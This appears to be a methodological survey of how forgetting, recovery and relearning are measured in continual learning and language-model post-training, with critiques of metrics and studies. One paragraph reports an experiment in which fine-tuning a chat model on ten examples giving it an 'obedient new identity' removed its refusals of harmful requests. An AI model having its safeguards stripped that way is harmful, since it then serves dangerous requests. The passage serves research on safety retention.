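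Baker and colleagues found that some systems never got back to their earlier performance. When a system did seem to recover, noisy scores made it hard to tell whether it really had, and hard to choose which score to compare it with. Fitting a slope to these uncertain recovery times compounded the noise. They recommend being especially wary of measures built on other measures, and checking whether a system has learned by using a threshold for each environment, even a simple one. A threshold would also fix another weakness of Performance Recovery. A system that never scored above 0.10 only has to get back to 0.10 to count as recovered, which may take very little training.

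*ARROW* uses the word "recovery" for a ratio of scores, with no time in it:

recovery = score after the second visit / score after the first visit.

A value above 1 means the agent did better after the second visit than after the first. On variants of CoinRun, a platform game, all three methods in the study scored above 1. But an agent that goes from 0.05 to 0.10 has a recovery of 2, while one that reaches 0.90 both times has a recovery of 1. Each visit had half the training of the study's single-pass experiments, and according to the study, the first visit may sometimes have been too short to learn the task. Some of the "recovery" would then come from ordinary further training.

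The ratio also doesn't show whether performance dropped between visits. An agent that stayed at 0.90 gets the same value as one that fell to zero and climbed back. *ARROW* measures the drop separately as maximum forgetting, which is the score after the first visit minus the last score before the second. Interpreting this measure also requires the actual scores. TES-SAC, one of the agents in the study, had low forgetting on Atari games, but *ARROW* notes that it had "nothing to forget" because it had barely learned them.

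*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines Disco103, a learning rule that researchers found by automated search rather than designing it by hand. Among other things, the study measures how long a run takes to reach a target based on the level that run attained. On a game in which a paddle catches falling balls, a run with a high learning rate passed its target after about 133,400 interactions and finished with a score of 0.974. A run with a low learning rate took about 500,200 interactions and finished at 0.995. The comparison is reasonable here because both runs ended near the maximum, but a run that levels off early at a poor score can also reach its own target very quickly.

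To measure recovery, Luo reversed the game's controls halfway through training and calculated the area under the score curve from then on. This measure needs no threshold, so no run is censored, and a learner that never recovers gets a low value. However, the area combines how far the score fell, how fast it rose and where it ended. A learner that stays at 0.50 has the same area as one that spends half the time at 0 and half at 1.

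The comparison with DQN, a standard agent that keeps training on stored experience, depended on the size of DQN's store. With the original store of 100,000 interactions, Disco103's area was larger by 0.516. DQN was ahead by 0.090 when Luo cut its store to match Disco103's, and by 0.315 when Luo emptied the original store at the switch. The runs lasted 174,000 interactions, with the switch at 87,000. If DQN stored each interaction once, the larger store would still have held about 13,000 interactions from before the switch at the end of the run, so DQN would have still been training on controls that no longer applied. The smaller store would have replaced all its old interactions about 29,000 interactions after the switch.

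### Drops and recoveries between tests

A learner can also lose a task and regain it without a revisit. When training on a new task begins, performance on old tasks may fall sharply and then recover as training continues, for instance because the learner is rehearsing stored examples. De Lange and colleagues named this pattern the stability gap in 2023. They found it in common continual learning methods by testing during training instead of only at the end of each task.

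The score table doesn't show a drop if the learner recovers before the next test. Suppose a learner scores 0.90 on task 1, falls to 0.30 early in task 2 and recovers to 0.85 by the end of task 2. Backward transfer is −0.05, and the forgetting measure is 0.05. Neither reflects the period when the learner failed most of its attempts at task 1, which could matter a great deal for a robot that has to work while it learns.

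*ARROW* uses two measures from De Lange and colleagues that count such drops. Average minimum accuracy takes the lowest score on each earlier task since the learner finished training on it, and averages these over the earlier tasks. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the score on the current task, k:

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × current score + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum accuracy.

If the learner in the example scores 0.80 on task 2, its average score at the end is 0.825, but its worst-case accuracy is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. As with CLEAR's backward transfer, a learner that never learned its tasks can't score well on this measure. On *ARROW*'s Atari games, which were visited twice, only the study's own method had a positive worst-case accuracy. The other two methods had negative values, so at their lowest points they did worse on some games than a random agent, which scores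 0 on the study's scale.

The lowest score in a series of tests is partly bad luck, just as the highest is partly good luck. For the robot with a constant success rate of 0.80, the lowest of nine tests of 50 episodes averages about 0.71, and the lowest of 100 such tests about 0.65. Testing more often is the only way to find a short drop, but it also makes a steady learner look less stable. Retesting the same saved network would show whether a low score was a real drop or bad luck.

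## What fast relearning does and does not show

When a learner needs much less training on its second visit to a task than on its first, it has often remembered something. But there can be other reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

| Explanation | What happened before or during the second visit |
|---|---|
| Retained knowledge | The learner kept part of what it had learned about this task. |
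| Transfer | Other tasks taught it something that also helps here. |
| Faster learning in general | Earlier training made it quicker at learning almost anything. |
| A stored copy | The system saved a network after the first visit and reloaded it. |
| Unfinished learning | The learner was still improving when the first visit ended, and the second visit completed the job. |

Savings, the share of the original training time that the learner is spared, can look high in all five cases.

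### Learning a task for the first time on a revisit

Suppose the competence threshold is 0.72 and an agent has reached only 0.60 when its budget of 10 million steps runs out. When it revisits the task, it reaches the threshold after another 0.5 million steps. It may have kept everything it learned on the first visit, but it had never been competent at the task, so it had no competence to recover. The extra 0.5 million steps completed its first acquisition of the task, which took 10.5 million steps in all.

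When coverage is low, many runs first learn a task when they revisit it. In Lillo and Cheney's main MiniGrid experiment, DFF learned only about nine tasks in total on first visits across all 20 runs, yet nearly every run succeeded on the key-and-door revisit. At least 11 runs must therefore have learned that task for the first time on the second visit, so an average relearning time that includes them mostly measures first-time learning.

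Evaluators should therefore report times on revisited tasks separately for runs in which the learner had reached the threshold before and runs in which it had not, and give the number of runs in each group. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, makes a similar split by limiting one analysis to 487 cases in which the agent's records were correct before a change. A failure to update those records can't be due to knowledge the agent never had. In streams with two changes, average scores over the next four affected tasks were 55.94 after the first change and 62.15 after the second. The tasks and changes differed, so the paper doesn't present the rise as evidence of faster recovery.

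### A twin that skipped the task

Splitting the times this way accounts for unfinished learning, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. An experimenter can isolate the effect of earlier exposure to a task by training a second model in the same way but without that exposure.

Suppose learner A needs 4.0 million steps to reach the threshold on task 1. It then trains on tasks 2 to 4, returns to task 1 and needs 1.0 million steps, so its savings are 75%. The twin has the same design and settings but trains only on tasks 2 to 4 before starting task 1. It needs 2.5 million steps to reach the threshold.

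| Part of A's original 4.0 million steps | Millions of steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still needed on the revisit | 1.0 | 25% |
| Saved even without earlier exposure to task 1 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Saved only with earlier exposure to task 1 | 1.5 | 37.5% |

A would have saved half of the 3.0 million steps without any earlier exposure to task 1. The exposure saved the other 1.5 million, which is 60% of the 2.5 million steps the twin needed. Dividing by the length of A's own first visit instead is also reasonable, as long as the paper says which denominator it uses.

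Comparing A with its twin can also reveal memory that doesn't show up in ordinary savings. Suppose A has lost plasticity and needs 4.0 million steps on the revisit, as many as it needed the first time. Its savings are zero, even if it still remembers something of task 1. If the twin has lost plasticity in the same way and needs 8.0 million steps, then A's earlier training on task 1 still halved the time.

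The comparison is imperfect because A has trained on one more task than the twin, and practice on any extra task might have made it a faster learner. Giving the twin a substitute for task 1 would reduce this problem. Task 1 may also have changed how A learned tasks 2 to 4. Relearning times vary between runs, so the experimenter needs several learners and a separate set of twins for each task tested.

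A comparison that takes less compute uses a fresh network, such as Lillo and Cheney's Scratch, which averaged 7.75 million steps on revisits, compared with 3.35 million for TeLAPA. The gap reflects TeLAPA's gain from all its earlier training, including on other tasks, so it doesn't show how much came from the earlier visit to the same task.

Another option is to make the comparison within a single model. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) does this with facts that link an entity and a relation to an answer (for example, a person and "birthplace" link to a city). The model learned some of these facts, lost them during later training, and then trained on them again alongside matched facts it had never learned. In every run, it relearned the old facts faster than it learned the new ones. Because the same network trained on both groups at the same time,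 a general change in learning speed would have affected both.

Relearning might have been faster only because the model had practised answering those particular questions, which could help it learn any answer to them. To test this, the researchers added a third group of facts, for which the model had first learned a plausible but wrong answer. If practice with the question were enough, the model should also have learned these facts faster than the never-learned ones, but it was slightly slower. The test isn't conclusive, because an old wrong answer may interfere and cancel out a benefit from practice. In this version of the experiment, relearning took about 19% fewer updates than first-time learning, and the size of the advantage varied threefold between runs.

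General gains in learning speed do occur, and *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) measured one. The study trained pairs of language-model copies. In each pair, only one copy's actions controlled its rewards during earlier training. Both copies then learned to produce new target sequences. Over the same training, the copies whose actions had controlled their rewards gained 4.02 points more reward than the others (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16) and were ahead in all eight pairs. They learned faster even on sequences that the earlier training had never rewarded.

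The study measured each gain from the copy's own starting score, so a head start didn't count as fast learning. On two of the four targets, the faster learners started with lower scores than the slower ones. Time to threshold can't separate a head start from fast learning, because a learner that starts at 0.60 and improves slowly may reach 0.72 at the same time as one that starts at zero and improves quickly. Plotting the whole learning curve shows both the starting score and the rate of improvement.

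Once comparison with a twin has shown that earlier exposure matters, experimenters can look for the part of the network that carries the benefit. *Lost but not erased* (2026) retrained speech models on a language they had learned early and then lost. It then swapped blocks of layers between these models and comparison models, trained the resulting models for 2,000 steps on the later language so that the swapped layers could adapt to the rest, and timed the relearning again. If the advantage moves with a block of layers, that block probably holds what remains of the early language.

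### Reloading a saved network

Comparison with a twin can't show whether the knowledge survived in the working network or in a saved file. Lillo and Cheney treat quick recovery on revisits as a practical measure of preserved plasticity, but Scratch-Reuse can recover quickly without any plasticity by reloading a saved network that already passes.

TeLAPA is harder to interpret, because a short revisit might come from its archived solutions to the same task or from transfer. Lillo and Cheney traced the ancestry of its starting networks and found that, for several revisits, those descended from the returning task's archive tended to do better, but ancestry wasn't assigned at random. A more direct test would hide that task's archive, along with any networks descended from it, and measure how much longer the revisit takes.

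Whether a stored copy counts as memory depends on the claim being made. A robot's owner may not care where its skills are kept, as long as there is enough storage and the robot can find the right copy. But someone who claims that a training method protects knowledge inside a network has to test the network without the stored copies.

### Ten visual tasks learned again and again

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, studied relearning over a longer sequence of tasks than most work of the time. They trained a network to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured, textured shapes, such as "is there a red object?" Training ran in ten episodes, each adding one question. Half the examples in an episode were for the new question, and the rest were split evenly among the old ones. An episode ended only when the network reached 95% accuracy on every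 question so far, tested on images it hadn't trained on, so unfinished learning can't explain the results.

Relearning a task took fewer examples than learning it the first time, except when the second task arrived. The network then needed more training to get the first task back to 95% than it had needed originally. After that, relearning took less training with each round.

New tasks also became easier to learn: the second was slower to learn than the first, but from the third onwards each needed fewer examples than the one before. The pattern was much the same when the sequence mixed questions about colour, shape and texture. Some of the speed-up in relearning may therefore have had nothing to do with remembering the particular task. Davidson and Mozer concluded that the network was mainly getting better at processing images in general.

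The example counts can mislead. Each pass through the training data had 45,000 examples, and the network was tested once per pass. In the tenth episode, each pass had 22,500 examples of the new task but only 2,500 of each old one. If both kinds of task reached 95% by the first test, an old task would seem to need only a ninth as many examples as the new one, even though the network had also been practising the other tasks throughout. Davidson and Mozer found similar results with other mixtures of old and new examples, so the uneven mixture is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

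They also tested retention more directly by copying the network at the start of each episode and training the copy on the new task alone. The more often the network had been trained on task 1, the more slowly the copy forgot it. Later relearning was therefore fast partly because there was less to relearn.

### Testing after a few examples

A full revisit takes a lot of training and changes the learner for the rest of the sequence. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, used a much shorter one. They saved a copy of an image classifier after each task. For every task in the sequence, past or future, they gave a copy 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples and tested it on that task. Each adaptation took ten weight updates. (The paper describes these numbers as examples per task in one place and per class in another, which makes a large difference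 for a task with ten classes.)

A network trained without protection against forgetting often did little better than chance on old tasks when given no examples. After five examples, it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost and came close to the accuracy of networks that had rehearsed stored examples throughout training.

That recovery could just mean that the tasks were easy to learn from five examples. Future tasks, which the network hadn't yet learned, serve as the control. Five examples raised scores significantly more on previously learned tasks than on future ones. A general gain in learning speed would help on both, so Inamdar and colleagues attribute the extra improvement to rapid reacquisition of earlier knowledge.

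This is a good but imperfect control, because the old and new tasks differ and those early in the sequence spend more time in the "old" group. Most of the sequences assigned classes to tasks at random or used rotations of the same digits, which limits the differences in difficulty. Comparing the same task before and after its place in the sequence would remove these differences, but the network would have had more training overall by the second test.

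Learned scores were roughly equal for all the methods, which suggested equal plasticity. But after ten examples of a future task, networks trained with EWC did much worse as the longer sequences went on.

Inamdar and colleagues also propose a measure of how quickly scores improve, called SAUCE. It rescales a network's errors so that its worst result is 1 and its best is 0, and then averages them over the range of examples. Lower is better. Because the rescaling removes the size of the improvement, a network that barely learns can still get a good score. Suppose one network's error falls from 0.80 to 0.79 after a single example and then stays there, while another's falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.10 over ten examples. SAUCE is 0.05 for the first network and 0.50 for the second, so the one that learned almost nothing looks ten times better. SAUCE should therefore be reported alongside the actual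 scores, as should backward transfer.

### Spurious forgetting in language models

Language models can lose an ability and regain it after surprisingly little training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model often keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply it to the task.

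To test this, they invented biographies for 200,000 people. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on answering questions about the same people, and finally on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

They then retrained the model on half of the old questions, in a single pass, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% if they did this within the first 150 steps of the last stage, and 96% if they did it at the end. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept the facts. A short relearning time is weaker evidence, because the model could be learning the same answers again.

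But the facts came from the biographies, which the model was trained on before it learned to answer questions. It lost the skill of answering, and the experiment doesn't show whether any of that skill remained. A model trained on the biographies but never on the questions might have done just as well after the same retraining. The retraining wasn't tiny either, since half the set would be 300,000 questions, at six for each of 100,000 people.

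In Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment, LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, stopped refusing them after training on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity. Its safety score dropped from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The model may have kept some of its earlier safety training, or refusing may just be easy to learn. The experiment did not test a similar model without safety training on the same ten refusals. If that model also reached 99%, the recovery would be no evidence that anything had survived.

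Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which forgotten facts partly came back without retraining on them. They trained a network on two sets of invented biographies and then only on new people, whose facts overlapped with one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

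They explain this with a small model of memory. The answers to the new facts all lie in one half of the vocabulary, so early training pushes the network's representation of every fact towards that half. For old facts with answers in the other half, the network then favours wrong answers from the new facts' half, although for most of them it still ranks the right answer first within its own half. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so the shared push leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the network has learned those details for the new facts, the push becomes a hindrance, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts build up and cause the lasting decline.

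A single accuracy score can't show whether facts are temporarily inaccessible or eroding. A network might have the same recall at the lowest point of the collapse as it does much later, after real erosion, but need very different amounts of training to recover in the two cases. Relearning time could help tell them apart if the experiment also includes a control for facts the network never learned.

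### Grouping recoveries by prior exposure

In an open-ended setting, there may be no clear first and second visit to a task. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) propose in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that recoveries be grouped by what the agent had met before, how long ago, and whether it now faces a familiar version or a new one.

In one example, an agent wanders through a simple game world of coloured beans. Some beans restore its food level and others its water level. Both levels start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per time step, and the agent incurs no penalty until one drops below zero, which takes about 1,000 steps if it eats nothing. An agent that tries some beans early can learn what they do long before it needs to know. When the first shortage comes, the evaluator records what the agent does first, how long it takes to recover and how large the shortage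 becomes. Quick recovery with a familiar colour suggests recall, while quick recovery with a new colour for the same kind of bean suggests transfer. The evaluator treats runs that end before any shortage as censored.

Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that grouping gives only partial evidence without a matched agent that lacked the earlier exposure. In this game, an agent's own behaviour determines which beans it meets, so agents that tried many beans early may be better explorers that would have recovered quickly anyway. The proposal is also still untested, because Meinert and colleagues leave comparisons between agents to future work.

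### When there is no time to relearn

There is a good case against giving any credit for fast relearning. A system that has to act at once and can't has failed, however quickly it could have recovered. At the end of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model answered only 11% of the old questions correctly, though it could regain 96% accuracy with retraining. Rehearsing 20% of the old data during training raised accuracy before any retraining from 11% to 77%, which is far better for someone who needs an answer right away.

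Retraining also requires someone to notice that an old task has returned, have labelled examples ready and wait for the training to finish, and a benchmark can hide these requirements. Inamdar and colleagues suggest that a few examples at the time of use could replace rehearsal during training. But they adapted a separate copy to each task, so their results don't show that one network could regain all its old tasks together. Meinert and colleagues add that experience can't be freely repeated outside a benchmark. An agent's actions change what happens next, and an opportunity to practise may not come back.

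For a chatbot that must refuse dangerous requests, or a robot that must stop when someone steps in front of it, the score without retraining is the one that matters, including its lowest value during the sequence, even if savings are 99%.

A factory that brings back an old product with a day's notice can collect examples and retrain before production starts, so it should compare systems by their scores after the amount of data and training it has time for. Time to threshold is useful if the deadline is flexible. Savings are less useful here, since a slow first visit alone can make them high.

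Researchers who want to know what a network has retained need a twin or a set of never-learned items for comparison, even if the network passes the task almost immediately. The factory can skip that comparison because production is the same whether a quick recovery came from memory of the old product or from experience with the others, at least until the factory introduces a product unlike anything the system has seen.

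## Retention counted question by question in language models

An average score treats a task's questions as interchangeable. This is reasonable for a set of cat photographs, but a general-knowledge test covers hundreds of unrelated facts, and learning one president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore compares a model's answers to each question before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained language model into a chatbot or a specialized model.

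### Four outcomes for each question

Suppose a model answers 300 questions, goes through more training and answers them again.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 150 (kept) | 30 (lost) |
| **Wrong before** | 30 (gained) | 90 (never known) |

Accuracy is 60% both times, although a tenth of the questions went from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. The score before training is kept plus lost, and the score afterwards is kept plus gained, so

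change in accuracy = gained − lost.

Backward transfer uses only this difference, which is zero here and would also be zero if the model had lost 100 questions and gained 100, or lost and gained none. The final score doesn't separate never-known questions from forgotten ones either. Of the 120 questions answered wrong, 90 were also wrong before and 30 were ones the model used to get right.

The table also gives a retention fraction. The model had answered 180 questions correctly, and it still answered 150 of them correctly afterward, or 83%. This is the kept fraction again, applied to single questions, where a question counts as kept if the answer is still right.

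### How guessing imitates forgetting

If these are multiple-choice questions with four options, the model may have forgotten nothing. Suppose it either knows an answer or picks an option at random. Three quarters of its guesses will be wrong, so 120 wrong answers imply 160 guesses, 40 of them lucky. The model therefore knew 140 answers, not 180. With accuracy a and k options, the share of lucky guesses is

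x = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

Suppose that after training the model still knows the same 140 answers and guesses again on the other 160 questions. Then 30 of the 40 lucky guesses become wrong, and 30 of the 120 unlucky ones become right. Guessing alone would produce the table above.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the changes due to chance. If F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, the corrected forgetting is

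F_true = max(F − x_before × (1 − a_after), 0).

In the example, x_before is 40/300 and 1 − a_after is 0.40, so the formula subtracts 16 questions and still counts 14 as forgotten. It subtracts too little because it assumes that a lucky guess turns wrong at the model's average error rate of 40%. A model that still doesn't know the answer will guess wrong 75% of the time. (The paper's own example, a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, reports corrected forgetting of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

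The formula can also miss real losses. A model that forgets an answer will still guess it correctly a quarter of the time, and those questions never show up as lost. Counting the questions that were wrong both times is enough to fix both errors. Under the same assumptions about guessing, with four options,

truly lost = (4/3) × (right, then wrong) − (4/9) × (wrong both times).

The first term accounts for forgotten answers that the model later guessed correctly, and the second removes lucky guesses on questions it never knew. In the example, this gives 40 − 40 = 0.

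Real models don't guess entirely at random. A model may rule out one option or favour the same option every time, which would produce fewer changes than random guessing. A safer baseline is the number of answers that change when the original model is tested twice with no training in between.

The paper includes a check like this, based on at least three runs of every test. It reports a second forgetting measure, calculated from questions on which two runs agreed before training and two agreed afterwards. For the unchanged model in the example, this stricter measure would reduce apparent forgetting from 10% to about 3%. The two measures correlated closely across subjects, so the paper's comparisons between subjects are probably sound, but the correlation doesn't show that the amounts of forgetting are right.

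### What post-training changes

The paper compared nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 subtests and calls forgetting of 10–20% moderate. One pair was Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The table gives percentages of all questions in each category, corrected with the paper's formula. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Category | Known before | Lost | Gained | Lost as a share of known |
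|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 79.1 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Knowledge | 60.8 | 20.6 | 10.8 | 34% |
| Common sense | 64.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 11% |
| Maths, multiple choice | 30.5 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 24% |
| Maths, free answer | 3.7 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 43% |
| All categories | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 20% |

The share of answers the model knew hardly moved overall, from 54.5% to 55.1%, but this hides large changes in both directions.

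Free-answer maths shows the floor effect. It had the smallest loss of any category, at 1.6% of questions, but the largest as a share of what the model knew, at 43%. The paper acknowledges that a loss can't exceed what the model knew, but sets this limit aside because most losses were far below their maximum. That doesn't make losses comparable between categories. The 43% is also uncertain because it is based on so few questions. A model that solves a hard problem one time in ten will usually fail the next attempt after a success, and so seem to have forgotten how to solve it. Correcting for multiple-choice guessing doesn't remove that kind of luck.

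The culture result also needs care because the category has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. In addition, the estimated share of known answers fell 32.9 points, from 79.1% to 46.2%. Forgetting must be at least that large, yet the corrected figure is 25.3. Much of the gap probably comes from forgotten answers that the model still guessed correctly.

Larger models showed less forgetting. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from right to wrong on 8.5% of the questions, and the 32-billion version on 6.7%. The larger model had answered far more questions correctly before tuning, so the gap is wider as a share of each model's original correct answers, at 17% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger.

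Training for step-by-step reasoning could bring both large gains and large losses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning examples gained 49.2% of the free-answer maths questions and lost 29.0% of the culture questions. Models trained on small reasoning datasets changed little outside maths, while some trained on large amounts of narrow data forgot much more. OpenMath2, a maths model, lost 28.8% of all questions.

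The paper found no systematic difference between reinforcement learning and training on written examples, and it suggests that the breadth of the data matters more. The comparison is only suggestive because it used existing models that differed in many ways. Averaging a trained model's weights with its predecessor's takes little compute and had worked elsewhere, but it did not reliably reduce forgetting here.

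### Problems mastered and lost during reinforcement learning

An experimenter can also count questions during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this setting in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* to study what they call correct-set turnover, the flow of problems into and out of the set a model can solve.

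They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, on 123,000 problems that a smaller model had failed in four attempts out of four. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a problem counted as mastered if all eight were correct. If M(t) is the set of problems mastered at step t,

retention = |M(t) ∩ M(t + Δ)| / |M(t)|,

which is the share of those problems that the model still masters Δ steps later.

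This fraction is conditional on acquisition, because M(t) excludes problems that the model never mastered. Those problems can't make retention look better, and a learner like B would have no retention to report. The figures for two methods may still cover different problems, as with nBWT.

Including problems that the original model never solved makes forgetting look less common. In the same study, Qin and colleagues collected 64 answers to each of 700 held-out problems from the original model and from the trained one. The original model never solved 240 of the problems, so the success rate on those could not fall. Standard training lowered the success rate on 91 problems, which is 13% of all 700 but 20% of the 460 that the original model had solved at least once.

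During standard training, accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of held-out problems that the model had once solved and now failed kept rising, to about 190 by step 450. The proposed remedy, ReMind, occasionally puts mastered problems back into the training data. If the model gets every answer right, the problem leaves the review queue; otherwise it returns for another review. Reviews made up about 2% of the training problems. With ReMind, the model lost about 155 problems, and its accuracy was 0.52 instead of 0.47. Both versions had solved about 500 of the problems at some point, so ReMind's advantage seems to come from less forgetting.

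The count of 190 forgotten problems is probably too high. If each test uses one answer, a problem with a constant success rate of 30% will eventually count as solved, and then count as lost in 70% of later tests. This is the same bias that comes from comparing with the best past score, applied to each problem separately. The difference of 35 between the methods is more informative because both were evaluated with the same test.

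### Early and delayed review

Qin and colleagues argue that restoring performance on a mastered problem takes much less practice soon after the success rate begins to fall. Updates made for other problems gradually lower that rate. While most of the model's answers are still correct, a little practice reinforces them, but once correct answers are rare, there is little to reinforce.

To test this, they took a model after 60 steps of training and selected problems on which all 16 sampled answers were correct. One copy of the model began reviewing these problems immediately, while the other trained on different data for 20 steps first. With early review, the share of problems with 16 correct answers stayed between 85% and 91%. With delayed review, it was between 78% and 84% during the 20 steps, then recovered but did not fully catch up. The largest difference between the copies was 14 problems,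 with the delayed copy retaining fewer.

This shows that review helped, but it does not establish the researchers' conclusion that restoring a problem takes sharply more training as the delay grows. They tested only one delay and measured how many problems the model retained, not how much training each one needed. The early group also had a 20-step head start on practice. A better test would give the same amount of review after several delays and record the time to recovery.

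### Noise from the all-correct rule

One wrong answer in 16 is enough for a problem to count as lost, so a model can seem to forget problems on which its success rate never changed:

| Constant success rate | Chance that all 8 answers are correct | Chance that all 16 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.97 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

In one audit of ReMind's queue, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained at least one wrong answer. A model with a 97% chance of solving each problem would give at least one wrong answer in 22% of such reviews.

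The gap between early and delayed review could also reflect a very small change in success rate. If all problems in a group had the same success rate, 88% retention would mean a rate of 99.2%, and 81% retention a rate of 98.7%. But the same gap would appear if the model could no longer solve 8% of the problems at all and stayed as reliable as before on the rest. Counting the correct answers out of 16 for each problem could distinguish these cases, which the all-correct rule can't do.

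Selecting only problems with a perfect result also causes regression to the mean. Testing the same saved model twice would measure the size of this effect. If only 85% of the problems that passed the first test pass the second, retention of 85% after more training is no evidence of forgetting.

The researchers also tested problems that had passed a review by step 200. At a later checkpoint, the model trained with ReMind failed the 16-answer test on 11.5% of them, and the model with standard training failed it on 15.3%. Noise affects both figures, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the researchers chose the problems by their results in the ReMind run. The standard model may never have mastered some of them, so its 15.3% may include problems it never learned as well as problems it forgot. Using only problems that both models had mastered would avoid this.

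It is also unclear how much ReMind gains from tracking mastery. On eight benchmarks, the average score was 60.25 with standard training and 64.06 with ReMind. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems, mastered or not, gave 62.92, about 70% of ReMind's improvement. Choosing randomly from only the mastered problems gave 62.40.

### What "never learned" means after pretraining

When a network starts from random weights, the experimenter can record when it first learns each task. There is no such record for a pretrained language model, which has been trained on an enormous amount of text, and nobody knows which questions it could answer if they were asked differently. "Never known" in the four-way table therefore means only that the model gave wrong answers in two particular tests.

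The prompt can greatly change how much a model appears to have forgotten. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* tested Qwen2.5 models before and after further pretraining on code or maths. With a chat-style prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but much of that loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. The models trained on code had often replied with code that contained the answer. Gains can also mislead, and the paper attributes much of the improvement after instruction tuning to models making better use of what they already knew.

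Several studies from 2026 try to distinguish what a model knows from what it does by default. *CapTrack* (2026) measures forgetting separately for underlying competence, default behaviour and compliance with required formats. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used an artificial grammar, so the researchers knew exactly which rules there were to learn. They trained models on the full grammar and then on sequences produced without some of its rules. The models' behaviour changed quickly, but their ability to represent and predict the missing structures declined only after much longer training. This resembles spurious forgetting, and a question-by-question table made soon after the behaviour changed would show those abilities as lost.

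The content of wrong answers can suggest why a model fails questions about a fact it learned earlier. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on 20 facts, one after another. When the training repeated each fact as a plain statement, the model later failed every question about 54 facts, counted across the runs. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The study suggests that the model may have lost access to the earlier facts rather than suffered general damage.

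Training on varied examples of each fact worked better for the facts. Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining them fell only from 83.3% to 73.9% over the 20 facts. But accuracy on 100 unrelated questions fell more, from 81.0% to 62.3%. A count limited to the 20 facts would miss this larger loss.

An evaluator could try several prompts and count a question as known if any of them produces the right answer. That rule is too generous on multiple-choice tests, since a model guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Requiring every prompt to succeed is too strict, like the all-correct rule. Each question's success rate over several prompts and repeated attempts, reported before and after training, is more informative.

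Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. After 64 failures in 64 attempts, the 95% upper limit for the true success rate is about 4.6%. On the 240 problems that Qin and colleagues' original model never solved, standard training raised the average success rate to 10%. Training may have taught the model new methods or made rare successes more common.

Invented facts avoid the problem because pretraining can't have included them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, the researchers knew which people had appeared in the model's training data and when. "Never learned" therefore has a clear meaning for such facts. However, they appear in a few standard phrasings over a short period of training, so a model may forget them differently from facts that appeared in thousands of different documents.
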